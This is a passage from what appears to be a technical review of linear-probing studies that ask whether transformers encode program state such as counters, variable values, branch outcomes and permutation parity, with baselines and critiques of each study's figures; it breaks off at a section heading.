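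L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later labels. If the probe needs few examples to find the pattern, the code is short. If it must memorise, the code is long, even if the probe is accurate by the end.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is the embedding, and code lengths are in thousands of bits.

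| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten probe configurations tested at this layer, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

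Code length also lets researchers compare quantities that have different numbers of possible values. Without the vectors, transmitting 1,000 program counters takes 5,000 bits if 32 values are equally common, and transmitting 1,000 branch outcomes takes about 881 bits if 30% of them are "taken". Researchers can report the fraction of these bits that the vectors save for each quantity.

### Which quantities come for free

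As with the vector (x + y, x − y) earlier, a linear probe gets the difference and the branch outcome for free from any vector that encodes both operands linearly. If mem[a] = u · h + r and mem[b] = v · h + s, then

mem[b] − mem[a] = (v − u) · h + (s − r)

provided that the subtraction does not overflow. With ridge regression, the same relation holds exactly for the fitted probes: if all three probes use the same vectors and the same λ, the weights for the difference equal those for mem[b] minus those for mem[a].

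Comparing the scores can still indicate whether the model has computed the difference. If a vector contains only the difference between two independent, equally variable operands, the probe for the difference has an R² of 1, but the probe for either operand has an R² of only 0.5. With scores like these, the model has probably computed the difference. If all three scores are close to 1, the comparison is uninformative.

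However, the operands must first be in the same vector. In dimitrisp's transformer, attention must select the right cell to bring them together. Selection is a much better test of computation because it is impossible for an additive readout, a sum in which each term depends on only one part of the input. A linear probe on the raw input can compute only such sums, even with a separate weight for each value of each cell.

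With two cells, mem[a] is the value in cell 0 if a = 0 and the value in cell 1 if a = 1. Adding one to cell 0 therefore adds one to mem[a] when a = 0 and has no effect when a = 1. An additive readout cannot capture this, because it gives cell 0 the same effect whatever the value of a. If the cells are independent, equally variable and equally likely to be the target, the best additive readout is the average of the cells, and its R² is one divided by the number of cells, or about 0.03 for 32 cells. Attention that gave every cell the same weight would produce this average.

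The next program counter is also a selection, but its baseline is much higher. If the machine jumps in a share q of steps, the best additive readout gives c a weight of q and the following address a weight of 1 − q. Its R² is q² + (1 − q)² when the two addresses have the same mean and variance and are independent of each other and of the branch outcome. For a machine that jumps in 30% of steps, this R² is 0.58.

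| Quantity | What the readout has to work with | Best linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| mem[b] − mem[a] | both operand values | R² of 1 |
| Branch outcome | both operand values | 100% accuracy |
| Following address | old program counter | R² of 1 |
| mem[a] | address a and all 32 cells | R² of 0.03 |
| Next program counter | c, old program counter and branch outcome | R² of 0.58 |

The last two figures assume varied programs. If a program's only instruction always reads cell 3, mem[a] is the content of cell 3, which a linear probe can read directly. Test programs should therefore vary the addresses, and researchers should calculate the additive baseline on the test data itself.

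### What "weak" can mean

An encoding is weak if a probe for it has low accuracy relative to suitable baselines. It can also be weak when the probe's accuracy is high, if the correct answers have small margins. The margin is the score the probe gives the correct value minus the highest score it gives any other value. A stronger penalty on the probe's weights shrinks both the weights and the margins, so margins are comparable only within the same probe or after rescaling. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a related measure, the probe's confidence, to track how strongly language models encode an arithmetic operator when one of the examples in the prompt is wrong.

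Margins matter for the branch outcome because the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose a model's readout of the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, and both operands are random 8-bit numbers. The sign is wrong in only about 1.6% of steps, because most differences are far from zero. But when the true difference is 1, the readout falls on the wrong side of the threshold 46% of the time. A probe could therefore score over 98% on random operands and be nearly useless for deciding whether a countdown has finished.

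An encoding may also be clear but appear late. If the branch outcome becomes readable only in the last layer, no earlier layer can have used that readout to choose the next address. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure this in language models that predict the output of short Python programs. They train a probe at each layer to predict the single-digit answer and record the first layer at which the probe is right. The probe also has a "none of these" class, so it doesn't have to name a digit when none is readable.

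The first layer at which a probe is correct can come too early by luck. If a probe guessed one of ten digits at random, independently at each of 28 layers, it would be right at least once in 95% of programs. Requiring two correct layers in a row would reduce this to about 22%, and three in a row to about 2%. These figures are only a rough guide because real probes at neighbouring layers don't guess independently. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings remain stable when they require two or three consecutive correct layers.

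A quantity may be spread over several positions. An address from 0 to 31 has five bits. If one position contains three of them and another contains the remaining two, a probe on the first position can identify the address 25% of the time and a probe on the second 12.5% of the time, while a probe on both vectors together can identify it every time. Testing positions one by one, as most of these studies do, would make this complete encoding look weak. Concatenating the vectors from all 33 positions of dimitrisp's transformer would catch such cases, but the probe would then have 8,448 input coordinates and could overfit much more easily. Averaging the vectors, as Leung does, keeps the input short but discards which position each part came from.

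## Which parts of program state can be read from small trained models?

Nobody seems to have published linear-probe results for a transformer trained to execute machine instructions. dimitrisp reports how often the SUBLEQ transformer gives the right output, but not whether a probe can recover the program counter, the operand values, their difference or the branch outcome from its residual stream. The evidence from small trained models therefore comes from related tasks: steering a robot around a grid, looking up variables, tracking rearranged objects and modular arithmetic.

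Some probe results for the SUBLEQ transformer can be predicted without an experiment, because whatever the model outputs correctly is linearly readable just before the matrix that produces the output scores. The model got every test state right, so a probe there should find the new content of cell b at that cell's position and the next program counter at the program counter's position. This argument doesn't cover the branch outcome, which the model never outputs, or the operand values, which it never has to output as operands.

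The closest published work, *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026), describes a network that learns to imitate a register machine whose registers hold numbers between 0 and 1. The network has a recurrent controller and separate parts for reading the instruction, choosing the operation, calculating, and writing to a register. Its state after each step can be read without a probe because the design fixes where that state is stored. For this reason, the network doesn't show where training would put the same quantities in an ordinary transformer.

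### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles. The programs use only five operations: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text contains five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after the program runs, and then the program. The text never shows the grids in between.

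At test time, the model receives five pairs of grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct. Although the task is to write a program rather than execute one, a model could hardly do it without keeping track of what the robot has done so far.

Jin and Rinard probed for the direction the robot faces, its position relative to the starting point, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. They used the vector from just before the model writes an operation to predict these features just after that operation. They averaged the vectors over all layers, so their results can't show at which layer a feature becomes readable. The table gives the accuracy in percent. The non-linear probe has two hidden layers.

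| Operations so far | Direction, linear | Direction, non-linear | Position, linear | Position, non-linear | Obstacle, linear | Obstacle, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 86.8 | 64.0 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 87.1 | 60.1 | 74.9 | 76.0 | 80.4 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 60.9 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 80.5 |
| 8 | 51.7 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 76.0 | 80.2 |

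The robot's direction is a clear example of information that is in the vector but not linearly readable. The linear probe reaches only 46.7% accuracy, while the non-linear one reaches 89.1%. Only two of the five operations turn the robot, so if all five were equally common, a probe that always gave the starting direction would be right 60% of the time after one operation.

The linear probe's 85.0% accuracy on position after one operation is misleading. Only one operation in five moves the robot, and obstacles block some of the moves. On the same assumption, always answering "still at the start" would be right at least 80% of the time, so the probe may not be reading position at all. After five operations, the chance that none of them was a move is 33%, and blocked moves make that answer right somewhat more often. The probe still scores 60.1%, so it is probably reading position in that case.

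The closest thing in this task to a branch outcome is whether the robot faces an obstacle, because that determines whether a move has any effect. The linear probe predicts this correctly about three-quarters of the time, regardless of how many operations the robot has carried out. A probe that had learned only how common obstacles are would have the same constant accuracy.

The programs in the training data have at least six operations, so grids from the first five steps never appear as outputs in training. The linear probe's accuracy for direction rises from 51.5% at the fifth operation to 59.9% at the sixth, the first step whose grids can appear as outputs. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign of some recall from the training data, but recall can't explain the scores for the earlier steps.

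### Does the probe do the interpreting?

The vectors might contain only a record of the input grids and the operations so far, and a probe could learn to work out the robot's situation from that record. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the operations, executed the same programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes on the original vectors. Random labels would not test this, because they destroy the structure of the program. If the vectors were only a record, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones.

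In the flipped version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the adversarial version, every operation changes meaning. For example, "move" turns the robot left. The table shows the geometric mean of the accuracies for the three features, in percent.

| Probe | Real meanings | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
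| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe does best on the real meanings, which is evidence that the model encodes something about the robot's actual situation. The linear probe's advantage is modest, though, at 5.9 points over the flipped version and 10.1 over the adversarial one. The 10.1-point gap is less reliable because four of the five operations turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, instead of two, which makes its direction harder to guess whatever the vectors contain. The flipped version swaps left and right, which doesn't change how often the robot turns. But that comparison may understate the encoding, because without obstacles the flipped path is a mirror image of the real one, and a probe might convert one into the other.

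Jin and Rinard also ran a test that comes closer to execution. They blanked out the output grids and forced the model to follow a given program, so that it had only the inputs and the operations. The linear probe did best on the situation one operation back, with 60.5%, compared with 59.8% for the flipped meanings and 51.5% for the adversarial ones. Most of the advantage over the adversarial meanings came from direction, where it ranged from 4 to 25 points depending on the number of operations. It was 1 to 6 points for position, and between −0.3 and 2.6 points for obstacles, usually close to zero. So there is little sign that the model linearly encodes obstacles, the one feature that resembles a branch outcome, although blank output grids are unlike anything in its training data.

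Linear probes become more accurate as the model gets better at its task. In the first half of training, the model writes repetitive programs, and only about 10% are correct. At one point it answers every task with nine "pick up a marker" operations. Probes can still score well at this stage because such repetitive programs leave almost nothing to predict. Their accuracy is lowest when the programs become more varied, then rises as the share of correct programs grows from 25% to over 90%.

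Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs have a squared correlation of 0.90. This figure comes from about ten snapshots of the model, and any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. The correlation is also across stages of training rather than across inputs, so a model could improve on both measures and still make its remaining mistakes on programs whose states it encodes well.

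### Variables that point to other variables

A SUBLEQ machine follows pointers to find mem[a]. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studies a simpler task of this kind. Each program consists of 16 assignments and a query. An assignment gives a variable either a digit, as in b = 8, or the value of another variable, as in q = b. If the next line is z = q and the query is for z, the answer is 8, three steps away. Answers are one to four steps away, and the programs include other chains of assignments as distractors.

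Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers and 512-dimensional vectors on 450,000 of these programs. It answered over 99.9% of the test programs correctly. To test whether the model keeps a table of all variables, as an interpreter would, they used a linear probe at the end of each line to predict the value of each of the 26 possible variables, or "unassigned".

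| Layer | Values of assigned variables | Complete state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.28% | 7.71% |
| 3 | 28.56% | 8.78% |
| 6 | 30.87% | 8.90% |
| 9 | 29.61% | 8.85% |
| 12 | 28.51% | 8.77% |

Layer 6 was the best of the twelve. Wu and colleagues give no baseline, but a rough one can be calculated. If every line assigns a new variable and the test counts all 16 line ends equally, there are 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 values to recover per program. A probe that always answered with the value just assigned, whatever the variable, would be right for the newest variable 16 times and, if the other values were unrelated, for a tenth of the remaining 120. That is 28/136, or 20.6%. The true figure for this rule is higher, since 70% of the lines copy a value that another variable already has. The probe's 30.87% may therefore reflect little more than the newest value.

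The best score for the complete state, 8.90%, is even less impressive. After the first line, the state is one variable, whose name and value the model has just read. A probe that got only this state right in every program would score 1/16, or 6.25%. To reach 8.90%, it would only need to get the state after the second line right as well, in 42% of programs.

### Where the values are

A model that answers almost every query correctly must encode the variables' values somewhere. Wu and colleagues looked for them with activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another input and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The other input was the same program with a different digit at the start of the chain, for example b = 3 instead of b = 8. If replacing a single vector changes the answer from 8 to 3, that vector carries the value.

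In most programs, attention in the middle layers copies the value along the chain, from the 8 in the first assignment to the b in q = b, then to the q in z = q, and then to the query. One attention head in layer 6 does most of the first step, and three heads in layers 7 to 9 do most of the next two. Three heads in layer 11, the last layer with a clear effect, bring the value to the position where the model answers. One of the middle heads takes part in both the second and third steps, so the model reuses at least some of its attention heads across steps. In programs with four steps, however, the signal disappears after the second step, and the patching does not show how the model completes the chain.

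Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the assignments needed for the query instead of the whole program state. This is doubtful, because information in this transformer flows only from left to right. When the model processes q = b, it has no information about which variable the last line will query. The vectors at each assignment must therefore be the same whether or not the query depends on it. If the model resolves q = b in programs where the query depends on it, it must also do so in programs where the query doesn't. Much of the program state may therefore be present, with each value encoded at the line that assigned it. The probes could not have detected this, since they read one vector at a time and only at the ends of lines.

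Wu and colleagues also used linear classifiers to select the parts of the vector at an assignment's right-hand side that best predict the digit there and the name of the variable on the left. They first reduced the vectors to 256 components, of which 10 were enough for the digit and 26 for the name. Swapping only these components between two programs changed the output as predicted in 92.17% of cases for digits and 87.08% for names. The result for names is more informative because attention must bring the name over from another position, whereas the digit may be the token at that position. Together, these results show that the model linearly encodes a single variable and its value where the program assigns it, and uses that encoding.

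Early in training, the model also learned the shortcut of answering with the digit from the first line. This raised its accuracy from 12% to 56%, because long chains often start there. The model still uses the shortcut after learning to follow chains. When the answer is on line 1, patching the final position at the second layer changes the output in more than 80% of cases, well before the layers where the model follows chains.

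This shortcut explains an unusual pattern of errors. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines and on chains of up to 13 steps. The model performed well when the answer came from later in the program, even with chains three times as long as any in training. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A probe could not have predicted these errors from the chain's complexity, because they occur on programs where the model relies on the shortcut.

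### A state that skips steps

Unlike an interpreter, a transformer need not pass through every intermediate state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models, mostly the small open model Pythia-160M, to follow a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the current order after each one. Three objects have 6 possible orders, and five have 120. The task represents a broader class of problems, because tracking five objects is as hard as simulating any machine with a fixed, finite number of states.

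Li and colleagues' results fit a method that combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, pairs into groups of four, and so on. They found no sign that the models apply the rearrangements one at a time. With four rearrangements, p₁ to p₄, the fourth position contains the combined effect of p₃ and p₄ after one layer, and of all four after two layers. It does not contain the state after three steps at any layer, although an interpreter would compute that state just before the final one.

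With this method, layer l has completed only sequences of up to 2ˡ rearrangements. Apart from lucky guesses, a probe for the current order should be right at the first 8 of the 100 positions at layer 3, the first 32 at layer 5, the first 64 at layer 6 and all of them at layer 7. Measured accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth, and deeper layers solve longer sequences. A score of 32% would therefore mean that a probe can read the state perfectly early in the sequence and not at all later on, rather than faintly throughout. Averages over many positions, like those for the variable table above, can hide this difference.

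Some models use a second method, which starts with parity. Any rearrangement is a series of swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of the current order, written as 0 or 1, is the exclusive-or of the parities of all the rearrangements so far, so only odd rearrangements change it. These models compute it in the early layers, with attention heads that focus on the odd rearrangements, and then work out the rest of the state by combining groups as before. A linear probe can read the parity well before it can read the full order. When Li and colleagues patched these models' intermediate vectors, the resulting mistakes were specifically orders with the wrong parity, so the models do use the parity that the probe reads.

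In models that use only the first method, a linear probe can't read parity at any layer, or can read it only at the last, even though the models output the correct order, which determines the parity. One possible explanation is that the last layer places the six orders of three objects at the corners of a regular hexagon, with even and odd orders alternating. A linear probe could then identify all six orders, because each corner lies in a different direction from the centre. But the three even corners have the same centre as the three odd ones, so no linear score could be positive for every even order and negative for every odd one. Li and colleagues do not report such a hexagon, but in the models that compute parity first, they found a triangular prism, with the even orders on one triangular face and the odd orders on the other.

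The models that compute parity first also differ from the others in their errors. All the models are nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then fail abruptly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy falls below 98%. In the models that compute parity first, parity remains correct at lengths where the full order is wrong, so the errors there come from the other part of the state. In the other models, parity and the full order fail at the same length.

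This fits the idea that a clearly encoded part of the state is more robust, but only when comparing parts within one model. Models in which parity is hard or impossible to read generally perform better on longer sequences than models in which it is easy to read. They don't need parity as an intermediate result, so its absence from the middle layers doesn't hurt their performance.

The order of the training data alone can determine which method a model learns. GPT-2 models learn each method about equally often. Pythia models tend to learn the first method if they were pretrained on ordinary text, and the second, which computes parity first, if they start from random weights. Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned by first training it to predict only parity. A probe result for one trained SUBLEQ transformer might therefore not hold for another with the same architecture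 and accuracy.

### States that the answer does not need

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, reports a case in which probes found no intermediate state. The input consists of four numbers a, b, c and d from 0 to 15, and the calculation is

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5.

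Belay first built transformers in which this calculation must pass through z₂ and z₃, and trained them on the correct values of both, so the two states are explicit by design. It also trained three transformers on the final answers alone, and all three mastered the task. Belay applied linear probes to one of these three and found no intermediate state that met the paper's criteria, so it did not attempt an intervention.

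This result is less surprising given that adding 8 to z₂ never changes the answer. If z₂ were 12 instead of 4, for example, z₃ would be 13 instead of 5, and the answer would still be 5. A model trained on answers alone can therefore discard the difference between 4 and 12. If a vector contained only the remainder of z₂ after division by 8, a probe for all 16 values could do no better than guess between two candidates, and would be right half the time.

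The model doesn't need to compute even that remainder. The answer equals (5a + 5b + 5c + d) mod 8, so a model can add up all four inputs at once without calculating z₂ separately. A probe for z₂ or z₃ can therefore fail even when the model's method is sound. An executor trained on complete SUBLEQ states has less freedom because it must output every bit of the new value in cell b, but it can also skip any intermediate result that its output doesn't require.

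In games too, probing results depend on which quantity the researcher chooses. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* finds that a small transformer trained on Sudoku solutions organises its vectors around rows, columns and boxes, the units to which the rules apply, rather than around individual cells. A researcher who probed only for the contents of individual cells would underestimate what the model encodes.

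### The scores side by side

None of these tasks contains an instruction that decides which instruction comes next, so the position in the program is the position in the sequence, which the input already gives. There is also no true branch outcome to probe for. The table compares the quantities researchers have tested with those of a SUBLEQ machine. Baselines marked with an asterisk are the rough estimates above, not figures from the papers.

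| Quantity | Model | Linear probe | Baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program counter, operand values, difference, branch outcome | SUBLEQ transformer (dimitrisp) | No published result | None | Unknown before the output |
| Direction of the robot | Karel model (Jin and Rinard) | 47–60% | 60% after one operation* | Weak, but a non-linear probe reaches 89% |
| Position of the robot | Karel model | 85% after one operation, 60% after five | At least 80% and 33%* | Partly readable after several operations |
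| Obstacle ahead | Karel model | 73–76% | Frequency of obstacles, not given | No clear sign of a linear encoding |
| Values of all assigned variables | Variable model (Wu and colleagues) | 30.87% | At least 20.6%* | Weak at the ends of lines |
| Complete program state | Variable model | 8.90% | 6.25%* | Almost unreadable from one vector |
| One variable's name and value | Variable model | Not given; swaps succeed in 87% and 92% of cases | None | Strong at the line that assigns it |
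| Current order of the objects | Permutation models (Li and colleagues) | Rises roughly exponentially with depth | 17% for three objects, 0.8% for five | Strong, but late for long sequences |
| Parity of the order | Permutation models | Early and accurate in some, unreadable before the last layer in others | 50% | Depends on the method learned |
| z₂ and z₃ | Answer-only model (Belay) | No qualifying state | 6.25% for 16 equally common values | Not found, and perhaps never computed |

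## Which parts can be read from language models that read code or track events?

Ordinary language models are not trained to execute programs step by step, so they may answer a question about a program without following its execution. Ordinary code also contains clues that the artificial tasks above exclude. A variable called "count" probably holds a count, and the value a program returns may already appear in its text. A probe can score well by picking up these clues, so the baselines matter even more than they do for small models.

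### The answer to a short program, layer by layer

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 24,300 short Python programs. Each program produces a single digit, and the prompt ends where the model has to supply it. There are six tasks with 4,050 programs each: passing a value along unchanged, arithmetic, choosing a branch, nested function calls, loops, and the same loops "unrolled", with the loop body written out once for each iteration. One loop, for instance, starts with a = 3 and b = 4 and replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + 1) four times. The pair becomes (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the answer, the final value of a, is 5.

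At each layer, a linear probe predicts the answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt, whereas Di Cicco's probe predicts only whether a model will succeed. Chen and colleagues trained their probe's "none of these" class on programs of the same kind whose answers have more than one digit.

At its best layer, the probe recovers the answer in 80% of programs, averaged over all models and tasks. It does best when a program only passes a value along (94%) and worst on function calls (63%). For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the code model that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, the figures are 96% and 72%. The model's own output is much less accurate. Judging from their counts, it gives the right digit for only about 30% of the function-call programs.

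That difference of about 40 points doesn't show that the model computes many answers it then fails to output, because the probe may have learned regularities that were unavailable to the model. The probe was trained on labelled programs from the same generator, and some digits are more common answers than others. Chen and colleagues don't compare the probe's results with those from a control task or an untrained network.

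### From readable to usable

A probe can recover an answer that the rest of the network cannot yet use. To test for this, Chen and colleagues use a method they call context-stripped decoding:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and store the vector at the last position after a given layer.
2. Run it again on a prompt that contains the question but not the program, and insert the stored vector at the same layer.
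3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Subtract the scores that the bare question produces on its own, because it strongly favours the digit 1.

If the correct digit now has the highest score, the later layers can decode the answer from the vector without the program's code. The first usable layer is the first one where both this test and the probe succeed. Chen and colleagues call the interval between the first readable layer and the first usable layer "brewing". It lasts 10.7 of 28 layers on average in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and takes up 24–42% of the depth across all the models.

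The start of this interval is less certain than its end. On average, the answer first becomes readable 10–19% of the way through the network, depending on the task. Over the first 15% of the layers, the probe's accuracy ranges from 20% to 72% across models and tasks, so some of these early successes must be lucky. The test that marks the end of the interval removes the program, whereas in an ordinary run later layers can still fetch information from it. A failed test therefore shows that the vector alone is not enough, but doesn't show that the model has stalled. Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the vector in place and blocking later attention to the code. The accuracy curves were almost the same (correlation 0.978), so moving the vector probably doesn't cause the failures.

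An independent test supports the idea that something changes at the layer where the answer becomes usable. Chen and colleagues inserted vectors into a different prompt and let the model choose any token, not just a digit. Vectors from before that layer produced the right answer in 3–18% of cases, depending on the task and layer, and vectors from that layer did so in 20–44%.

### Four ways a run can end

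The two tests divide the runs in which the answer is readable at some layer into four groups:

- *Resolved*: the answer becomes usable and the model outputs it.
- *Overprocessed*: the answer becomes usable, but the model outputs something else.
- *Misresolved*: the answer never becomes usable, and context-stripped decoding gives one wrong digit an average probability of at least 50% over the last quarter of the layers.
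- *Unresolved*: the answer never becomes usable, and no digit reaches 50%.

The table gives the depths as averages over all 16 models and the outcomes for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent.

| Task | First readable | First usable | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 10.0 | 52.2 | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Choosing a branch | 17.2 | 49.6 | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
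| Loop | 11.8 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loop | 15.8 | 43.4 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| Function calls | 18.5 | 48.4 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Arithmetic | 19.0 | 45.0 | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |

Function calls and arithmetic are about equally hard for the model, but it fails on them at different stages. Increasing the number of arithmetic steps from two to four raises the Overprocessed share from 25.4% to 47.5%, so the model more often reaches the right answer and then loses it. Increasing the depth of function calls from one to three raises the Unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4% and leaves only 2.5% of runs Resolved. The layer where the probe first reads the answer hardly changes in either case.

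Runs in the last two groups can still end with the correct output. This happens in 41.1% of them when the program only passes a value along, probably because the model can copy the digit from the program at a late layer. It happens in 10.6% when the program uses function calls, which is close to the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

Reinserting an earlier vector can correct some of the errors. For Overprocessed runs, Chen and colleagues mixed the vector from the first usable layer back in two layers later, at a weight of 30%. This corrected an average of 47.8% of the wrong outputs across tasks. It also made some correct runs wrong, with between 60% and 96% staying correct, depending on the task. For Unresolved runs, mixing the first readable vector into a layer near the output corrected 22–38% of the wrong outputs.

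### Loops and branches

Unrolled loops are harder for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B than ordinary ones, although the computation is identical. The answer becomes readable at about the same depth in both, but becomes usable less often when the loop is unrolled. This suggests that keeping a loop counter is not the main difficulty, since an unrolled program has no counter. However, the loops run only two to four times, and keeping track of the position among identical lines may be just as hard.

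Chen and colleagues traced part of the difference to two late MLPs. In programs that update two variables at once, they copied the outputs of the MLPs at layers 25 and 26 from a loop into the unrolled version of the same program. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's score and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying only the layer 26 output closed 59.8% of the gap and corrected one answer, while a control that copied it from an unrelated program closed 29.5% and corrected none.

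No probe in this work directly predicts which branch runs, but in the branching programs the answer can reveal it. One program returns 7 if the input is at least 42 and 3 otherwise, so a probe that predicts the digit also identifies the branch. The high Resolved share for this task suggests that a model can make the result of a simple comparison usable. This is weaker evidence than a direct probe would provide, because both possible answers appear in the text and guessing between two branches is right half the time.

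### Variables in ordinary code

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran human-written reference solutions to two well-known sets of Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, and probed four code models for the final value of a variable. No model's probe was clearly more accurate than picking at random from the values that appear in the program, which is right about 31% of the time because the right value is often among them. The probes mostly scored 28–37%, compared with 10% for picking at random from all possible values.

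These models must encode the final values of variables for at least the 70–75% of questions they answer correctly, because the value has to be linearly readable just before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha focus mainly on the questions the models get wrong, where a low score is less surprising. In a more controlled test, six models had to follow a variable through Python programs whose text does not contain the value asked for. Even when the models answered incorrectly, probes recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the stricter baseline. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that some of the data and code behind their paper are not public, so it is hard to say why the two tests differ so much.

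In a text task where objects move between boxes, probes of language models recovered a box's original contents with 54–87% accuracy but its current contents with 0–29%. A probe that seems to track a changing state may therefore be reading the state that the text first gave.

The nearest evidence on loop counters concerns a variable's role rather than its value. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) sorted variables in real code by eleven roles from the psychology of programming. A "stepper" moves through a predictable series of values, as a loop counter does, and a "gatherer" accumulates a total. They probed five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, comparing each variable that has a given role with a similar one that does not.

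The probes separate the two with an AUC of about 0.91, averaged over all roles. On a smaller set of pairs, Vasson and colleagues replaced the variable's name with a neutral one, and the probes still reached 0.88–0.89. On these pairs, a classifier given only the text of the program up to the same point scored 0.72, and one given only the name scored 0.49. The models therefore encode something about a variable's role that simple text statistics do not capture.

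The encoding is less precise than the AUC suggests. Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81–88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the text classifier, but with a fixed threshold they still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. For steppers, the AUC ranged from 0.68 in JavaScript to 0.97 in Python, so a result for one programming language may not hold for another.

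Accuracy also depends on where in the statement the probe is applied. At the second of the four layers tested in each model, a probe on the variable's own name could barely tell an original program from an edited one (50–59%), but a probe at the end of the statement succeeded in 79–92% of pairs. When the model reads the name in an assignment, it has not yet read the expression that determines the variable's role. These results don't show whether a model encodes how many times a loop has run, because a variable's role as a stepper stays the same in every iteration while its value changes.

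### Counting to three

A small forum study from August 2026 tests a running count directly, using a login system instead of a program. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general language model, read about 4,000 artificial sessions in which an agent logs in, logs out, reads and writes. Three failed login attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. A session can be in one of six states: logged in, logged out with zero, one or two failed attempts, locked, or any point after the agent has broken a rule. The text never mentions the state, and the third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two.

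A linear probe identified the state with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that reads only the transcript and 20% for always guessing the most common state. The probe made about half as many errors as the transcript classifier.

The model tracks the order of events. Logging in and then out leads to a different state from logging out and then in, although the events are the same. Where only the order determines the state, a method that ignores order can be right at most 60.4% of the time, and the probe scored 80.8%. An untrained network did much worse.

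The exception is the count of failed attempts. The probe correctly identified "two failed attempts" only 70% of the time, compared with 96% for the clearest states, and mostly confused it with "locked". On sessions where only the order of events is informative, it distinguished these two states correctly in 50.8% of cases, no better than chance. No layer was meaningfully better, and stating the rules at the start of the session raised the figure only to 56%. In a program, the number of failed attempts would be a counter, and the lockout would be a branch that depends on it.

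The errors also become more common over time. Directly after the second failed attempt, the probe identifies the state correctly in 82% of cases. This falls to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to 10% after five to eight, while accuracy on "locked" rises from 59% to 96%. The study attributes this to the model becoming increasingly certain of a lockout, but the probe could also be the cause. If long quiet stretches are more common after a lockout in the training sessions, a probe that can't detect the number of failed attempts would be more accurate if it used the length of the quiet stretch instead.

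When a probe gives the wrong count, the model may have encoded a wrong count or none at all. To distinguish these cases, the study trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their answers wherever the original probe had been wrong. If the model had encoded a definite wrong state, both probes should have found it. They agreed in only 34% of cases, and in no more than 62% for any pair of states that the original probe confused. The original probe had been 79–93% confident in these wrong answers, so its confidence did not reliably indicate whether the model had encoded a state.

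The split-half test takes minutes and would be worth adding to most probing studies. Its result is consistent with the model not encoding the count, but it would be the same if the model encoded the count in a form that no linear probe can read. The result is also hard to reconcile with the drift towards "locked", since two probes that both rely on the length of the silence should make the same mistakes. The study covers one small model and one set of rules, and the model only read the sessions, so the study doesn't show whether the model would have tried to log in to a locked account.

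### Steps that a model skips

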